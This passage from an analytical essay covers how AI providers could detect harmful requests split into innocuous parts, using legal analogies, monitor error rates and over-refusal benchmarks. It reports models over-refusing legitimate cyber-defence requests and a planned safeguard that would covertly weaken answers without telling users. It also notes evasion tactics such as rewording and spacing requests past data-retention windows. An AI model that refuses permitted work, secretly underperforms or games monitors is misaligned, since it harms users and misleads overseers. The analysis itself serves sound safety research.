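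The majority added that people have innocent reasons for splitting deposits. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce her chance of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide his wealth from a former wife. The judges also cited an example from a century earlier, when a man could lawfully avoid a tax on cheques of twenty dollars or more by writing two cheques for ten.

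According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence that the defendants knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994. Prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant acted to avoid the report, but they no longer have to prove that he knew splitting was a crime.

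Banks work to a lower standard of proof because they only have to report suspicions. In guidance issued jointly with bank regulators, FinCEN (2025) explains that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the deposits to avoid reporting. Structuring can involve any amounts and can be spread across several people, banks and days, so no fixed total can define it.

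PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering raising reporting thresholds and taking into account how long a bank has known a customer. The second change resembles the proposal to answer sensitive questions only for accounts that an AI company has known for years, and it has the same drawback for new customers.

An AI provider could also look for signs of evasion. If a user is refused an answer and then asks for the same information in five parts, that sequence is better evidence of a purpose to evade than the five questions alone. Similarly, Ratzlaf's visits to the banks were stronger evidence because the casino had told him about the reports. But a nurse who thinks the refusal was a mistake may also split the question. If 1,000 users do this and 20 of them plan harm, a rule against evasion would also penalize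 the other 980.

Congress had a stronger case for punishing evasion by itself than an AI provider has, because the bank's report is a small burden on an honest customer and investigators need it. A refusal denies the user the whole answer and is sometimes wrong. Evading refusals is therefore a reasonable ground for reviewing an account, but it doesn't prove that the user planned anything harmful.

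### Secrets made of public facts

Suppose a government agency publishes the leave dates of its four bomb-disposal teams on four separate pages. Each page is harmless, but a table combining them would show the one week when nobody is on duty. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that qualifies for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. These conditions closely resemble the formal definition of a decomposition attack. In July 2026, the implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations were still based on this order.

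Under the order, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, or classify it to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. People with authorised access may challenge a classification decision before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

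People outside the government can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1* that the exemption for national secrets covers only information that is "in fact properly classified", so an official's decision to mark a document as classified is not supposed to be enough to withhold it.

The mosaic argument goes further than the rule on compilations by allowing an agency to withhold a single harmless item because an adversary might combine it with others they already have. In CIA v. Sims (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in its secret research on controlling human behaviour. Observers might have used those names to identify individual researchers, whom the CIA was entitled to protect as intelligence sources. The Court relied on a statute about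 protecting sources, not on the rules for classifying documents.

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen accepted the theory's basic logic but warned that agencies could use it to justify withholding almost anything. Nobody can prove that a document would be useless to every adversary, because nobody knows what each adversary already has. Pozen argued that courts should examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to the agencies.

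His criticism applies even more strongly to a chatbot. An official who classifies the table of leave dates can read all four pages, whereas an AI provider may see only one question and have to guess the rest. A provider that refused every question that could complete someone's plan would refuse nearly all questions.

A provider could copy the order's requirement to identify the damage. Before blocking a combination of requests, its monitor would have to name the harmful aim and explain what the next answer would add. That would rule out flags based only on a suspicious topic, but the monitor would also need evidence that the harmful explanation is likely. A language model could link questions about a neighbour's birthday, her nut allergy and a cake recipe to a poisoning plot, even though almost everyone who asked them would be trying to bake her a safe cake.

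### Orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare a requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If a customer splits an order into several purchases, the supplier has to examine them together. If the parts come from several suppliers, each has an incomplete record, much as an AI company does when a user divides a task among different companies' chatbots.

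In the United States, a 2024 White House framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, not a legal duty for all suppliers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Two months later, his administration's AI Action Plan called for a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Such sharing could reveal an order split among suppliers only if they could recognise the same customer or compare what each had sold.

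DNA suppliers have an advantage over AI companies because they can test whether the pieces in a set of orders match part of a known sequence. There is no complete catalogue of harmful plans to compare a set of questions with.

### Which tests an AI provider could use

| Legal test | What someone has to decide | What the decision requires | Possible use by an AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed inference | Do the words suggest that the author intends or endorses the harmful meaning? | The text and its setting | Checking what the model writes |
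| Fixed total | Do one person's transactions exceed a set amount in a day? | A common unit and a known customer | Choosing accounts to review |
| Purpose of evasion | Did the person split the transaction to avoid a report? | Evidence of motive | Deciding whether to investigate further |
| Added revelation | Does the combination reveal something damaging that no single item does? | All the relevant items | Requiring a specific reason for a flag |

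The fixed total is the easiest test to automate, and the DNA suppliers' comparison with known sequences is similarly easy. Neither requires questioning the customer, but both miss anything that nobody has included in the total or put on the list.

The test of added revelation can be applied to AI requests if the provider has all the pieces and can describe the danger. If the provider has only one piece and imagines the others, it is making the mosaic argument.

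Endorsement is a useful test of the model's own answers. A chatbot that summarises a threatening letter for its recipient doesn't endorse the threat, but one that makes the letter more frightening at the sender's request helps him deliver the threat. The test is less suitable for judging users, because a user like the stranger who asks about number 12 doesn't endorse anything.

In libel cases such as Mrs Nichols's, a judge decides whether the article could have the harmful meaning, and a jury decides whether readers understood it that way. A provider could similarly have an automatic filter make the first decision and a person with the full conversation make the second. But that person would not have witnesses like those who told the court what Mrs Nichols's neighbours had been saying about her.

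A hearing matters most for deciding whether someone acted to evade the law. In a case that the Supreme Court cited in Ratzlaf, a man deposited a large cash gift in amounts below $10,000, and the government tried to take the money. He said he wanted to protect the privacy of the donor, an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and feared that burglars might find out about the cash. An appeals court held that a jury could believe him, so the government couldn't win without a trial.

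The deposits alone would have looked the same if he had been laundering money. An automatic filter has only the equivalent of the deposits to work from. It can prompt the user for an explanation, but a wrongdoer can type the same explanation as an innocent user, and there is no way for the filter to hear from a witness like the old woman. A provider that wants to punish users for evasion therefore needs to let them submit evidence and have someone other than the filter assess it.

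## False alarms, and what to do short of refusing

If a company lets users contest its decisions, someone has to read their explanations, and the number of explanations depends on how often the detector is wrong. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares accounts, and it caught 85 per cent of attacks at a setting that refused 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations. With the same error rates, a service that received 100 attacks and a million harmless conversations would catch 85 attacks and refuse 43,000 harmless conversations, so only about one refusal in 500 would stop an attack.

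Even with a stricter threshold, the monitor would refuse more than 200 harmless conversations for each attack it stopped. At the setting where it caught 65.8 per cent of attacks and refused 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations, it would stop 66 of 100 attacks and refuse 14,700 of a million harmless conversations.

A second stage helps much more. Suppose a slower model rereads everything the monitor flags at the first setting, recognises 80 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations. The service then refuses 68 attacks and 430 harmless conversations, so about one refusal in seven is correct. Each stage multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false-positive rate:

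$$\frac{\text{attacks refused}}{\text{harmless conversations refused}} = \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{0.85}{0.043} \times \frac{0.80}{0.01} \approx 0.16$$

The 1 per cent figure is doubtful because the second stage receives only conversations that the first stage flagged as suspicious. A model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary traffic might wrongly flag 20 per cent of the harmless ones among these. The service would then refuse 8,600 harmless conversations, and fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be correct. A company should therefore test its second stage on conversations that the first stage flagged.

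Anthropic compares its own second stage to passing a customer's request up to a manager. A human manager who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about 3,600 hours, or two years' work, to check all 43,085 flags from the first stage. Checking the 498 left after a good second stage would take about a week.

### Measurements of over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound harmful. One early test, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest identified models' fixation on particular words as a main cause of false refusals. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) notes that OR-Bench also includes a smaller set that is hard even for strong models, and a set of toxic prompts to discourage models from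 answering everything. Because the harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, a model's refusal rate on OR-Bench will be much higher than its rate on ordinary traffic.

The results also depend on the test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused many more harmless prompts on XSTest than on OR-Bench. In one case, Llama 2 declined to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, saying it would not help to harm "any living being". Two automatic judges agreed almost perfectly on the models' over-refusal rates (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harmful answers in borderline cases (0.36). Researchers can therefore measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests more reliably than how well it prevents harmful answers.

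*AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests 12 models that accept audio, combines the two kinds of error in one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times R \times (1 - O)}{R + (1 - O)},$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $O$ is the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing. But the score treats the two errors as equally important. A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.94, and so does a model that refuses 90 per cent and 1 per cent. With a million harmless requests, the first would wrongly refuse 100,000 and the second 10,000.

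### People whose work sounds dangerous

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from the competition, all legitimate. The models refused 12.2 per cent overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent.

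The models refused no requests about reading system logs, but they refused 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8 per cent of those about closing security weaknesses. Because these rates count vague answers as refusals and all three models date from 2024, the rates are a poor guide to how often the newest models refuse. The differences between tasks are more informative. Defenders' requests look most like attackers' requests when they involve attackers' tools, which is also where defenders need the most help.

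Changing a few words in a request would not solve the problem of false alarms. Requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for requests without them. Yet a classifier given only the presence of such terms or of a claim of authorisation predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.57, little better than guessing, while one that used the meaning of the whole request reached 0.83.

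An attacker can avoid these refusals by using a model without safeguards, but a defender's employer may forbid using one. Campbell and colleagues also worry about automated defenders, because a person can rephrase a refused request, while a software agent may fail without alerting anyone and leave the system exposed.

Lawyers and courts may have the same difficulty. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that they refused more often when a request was presented as coming from a legal authority. People who write about their own ethnic or religious group also risk false alarms, because a hate-speech classifier can treat the group's name as a sign of hatred, as the one trained on *Latent Hatred* did.

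### The privacy of everyone else

Detectors that compare conversations need a record of them, and because a company can't know in advance whose conversations will matter, it has to store everyone's. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble. Hackers may steal the records, a court may demand them, and employees may read them out of curiosity. Comparing messages is a further intrusion, because a system that can infer a burglary from three questions can also infer other things a user never stated, such as a pregnancy.

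Companies reply that they can limit what they keep and who sees it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. The company says it logs every time a person looks at the data, does not train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

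Deleting records after 30 days protects people from false alarms as well as from theft of their data. The web developer whose requests, made months apart, matched the components of a phishing site would never have two of them on record at once. But an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out requests in the same way. Someone who needed ten pieces could wait 31 days after each request and finish in about nine months, a delay that would deter many thieves but perhaps not a government.

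Staff who see only aggregate summaries of large groups learn little about any one person, but they must trace a group back to its accounts before they can act. Storing a list of attack components for each user, as Isak and Dressman do, reveals less than storing their messages, but it still labels people.

Human review protects users from a machine's mistakes, but it means a stranger reads their conversations. In the example above, reviewers would read 43,000 harmless conversations after one stage and 430 after a good second stage. A more accurate detector therefore protects privacy, even if the company has to store some data to build it.

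### Asking about purpose and correcting premises

Since so many flags are wrong, a company needs responses that burden an innocent user less than a refusal. The mildest is to ask what the information is for, but Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that the answer can make a refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said, for example, that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. The rate was 50 per cent when the request also contained an attacker's vocabulary.

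The students may have explained themselves mainly when a task looked risky. To check this, the researchers reworded refused requests so that they no longer included the explanation, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of that fall may come from trying again, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. The rates also imply that only about one request in twenty included such an explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often make them falsely.

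Cisco Talos found the opposite error in hackers' logs, where programming agents accepted false claims of permission. In both cases, a statement anyone can type had too much influence. A company can get better evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two expanded verification programmes through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. These programmes help established organisations more than students or people who work alone.

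Asking works better when the user has no reason to lie. After the question about high bridges, for example, a chatbot can ask whether the user is thinking of hurting themselves, say where to get help, and wait for the reply before it lists any bridges.

A question that may rest on a false premise calls for a conditional answer. Models that looked for false premises in questions about cancer also began to dispute true ones, so a correction can itself be a false alarm. A conditional answer reduces the harm from both missing a false premise and disputing a true one. The chatbot could tell the patient that its dietary advice assumes her oncologist has ruled out more chemotherapy, and that she should ask about this first if nobody has told her so. If her premise is true, she only has to read one extra sentence.

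A chatbot can also write what the user needs but leave out the accusation. The notice in the lobby could ask anyone who has seen the missing parcels to return them, without assuming the neighbours took them.

### Answering at a safe level of detail

Under OpenAI's safe-completion training, a model can answer fully, give general guidance without the practical details, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. A question about car thieves' most effective methods, for example, gets a broad account of well-known ones. When asked the question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

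Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had trained to either refuse or comply. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

A second comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave more safe answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about crime. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark,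 so a model can score higher just by adding a warning.

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the difference across all answers was even larger.

OpenAI had outside reviewers compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. The reviewers found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3's in 32 per cent. For the two smaller versions, the figures were 53 and 30 per cent. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

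But the reviewers were judging answers to other people's questions. A pyrotechnician who needs one number may find a long, polite answer that omits it as useless as a refusal, and perhaps more irritating because it takes longer to read. It would be better to ask the original users whether they could finish what they were doing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

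### Passing the request to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 introduced another response, which is to have an older, less capable model answer instead. This happens when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model. The older model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user receives a notice of the switch. The justification is that an answer from a model the user could already use adds little to what a wrongdoer can do.

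Switching models disrupts the user less than a refusal does, so Anthropic could set the classifiers to act on weaker evidence. The company said at launch that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they switched models in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

False alarms affected some users more than others. Anthropic at first switched models for most requests about biology and chemistry. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these switches by about 85 per cent, with the clearest benefit for people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. The company must therefore have come to think most of the earlier switches unnecessary. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* still advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. It also explains that the classifiers check files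 and search results, so text that the user didn't write can cause a switch.

False alarms also affected programmers. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, Anthropic said a new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on a coding test because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the two share an underlying model and the tasks were unrelated to hacking.

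How much a false alarm lowers performance depends on whether a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a drop from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. The much older Claude Opus 4 gets about 74 per cent of the same questions right, so blocked questions were probably marked wrong in the lower score. In a test of agents that let Opus 4.8 take over, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 handled throughout and 17.6 per cent on those that Opus 4.8 took over.

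Attackers can still get help from the weaker model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model after it took over. Switching therefore limits how much help an attacker gets, which is useful if the task needs the strongest model. It doesn't stop a man who wants a more frightening letter, because the weaker model writes well enough for that. And no switch happens when a request is one piece of a larger plan and looks too harmless to trigger the classifier.

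Anthropic originally planned a safeguard that would make Fable 5 give less effective help with requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Willison describes a "huge outcry", and Fortune (2026) reports that even AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected. The company apologised and made the safeguard visible. A visible safeguard shows attackers which requests to reword. But users who don't know that an answer is deliberately worse can't contest the decision or look elsewhere, and may rely on bad work.

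### Delay, review and suspension

A pause gives a slower model or a person time to check a conversation before the AI acts. Pausing is worthwhile before an agent sends out a company's data, since nobody can get the data back. It is less suitable when someone is defending a system from an attack, because they may lose the system while waiting.

Review suits conversations in which the model has already refused, because there is no answer left to block. Suspension does the most damage if the flag is wrong, because the user loses all their work with the service, not just one answer. In the example, about 499 of every 500 suspensions would fall on innocent people with one stage, and six in seven would even after a good second stage. A company should therefore look for separate evidence, such as a payment card shared with an account it has already linked to an attack, before it suspends anyone.

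### Removing dangerous knowledge in training

All these responses require someone to guess what the user intends. A developer can avoid guessing by training a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't monitor or suspend people who use their own copies.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general programming. In a test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi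 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the version without cuts had gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the cuts prevented only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. The rest probably came from better general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also says that the model is Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with anything K3 had already learned about hacking. The experiment is therefore better evidence about keeping a model from learning new things than about removing what it already knows.

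*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, confirms that the released model is still dangerous. In tests on three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations in June.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may work better where the danger lies in a small body of specialised facts, as it may for some biological weapons, than in hacking, which is largely skilled programming. It also denies that knowledge to defenders and vaccine researchers, even if they can prove who they are. Someone who has the missing material can restore the knowledge by training a downloaded model on it.

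### Matching the response to the harm

The best response depends on the probability $p$ that a flag is correct, the damage $L$ that the company can still prevent, the share $e$ of that damage that the response would prevent, and its cost $c$ to an innocent user. Its expected benefit is

$$p\,e\,L - (1-p)\,c.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.2 per cent, as with the one-stage monitor. Switching to a weaker model prevents half the damage and costs an innocent user £1, while refusing prevents 80 per cent and costs £10. If the damage would be £100, both responses do more harm than good, and the model should answer as normal. At £5,000, each switch gains about £4 on average, while each refusal loses about £2. At £50,000, refusing is best, with an average net benefit of about £70, compared with £49 for switching.

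| Kind of harm | Response if minor or reversible | Response if severe or irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Implied threat to someone else | Ask what the reader should understand by it | Decline to sharpen the wording, and offer a plain alternative |
| Implied danger to the user | Answer, and ask how they are | Ask first, offer help, and leave out anything they could use to hurt themselves |
| False premise | Give a conditional answer | Correct the premise before giving advice |
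| Assembled harm | Answer, and keep a short record | Switch models or pause, then review, and suspend only on further evidence |

When a message implies harm or rests on a false premise, the chatbot can fix the problem in its reply, because the danger is already present in that message. If the chatbot's question or correction is mistaken, the user can easily put it right in the next message.

When a user combines several answers to do harm, wording each reply carefully helps less, because each answer may already be acceptable on its own. The AI company has to restrict the account or switch the user to a weaker model before the user gets the last piece. If the plan could kill many people, the company is justified in switching models on weak evidence and accepting many false alarms. It usually makes more sense to keep answering until the evidence is stronger if the user is building a phishing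 site that the hosting company can take down within hours.
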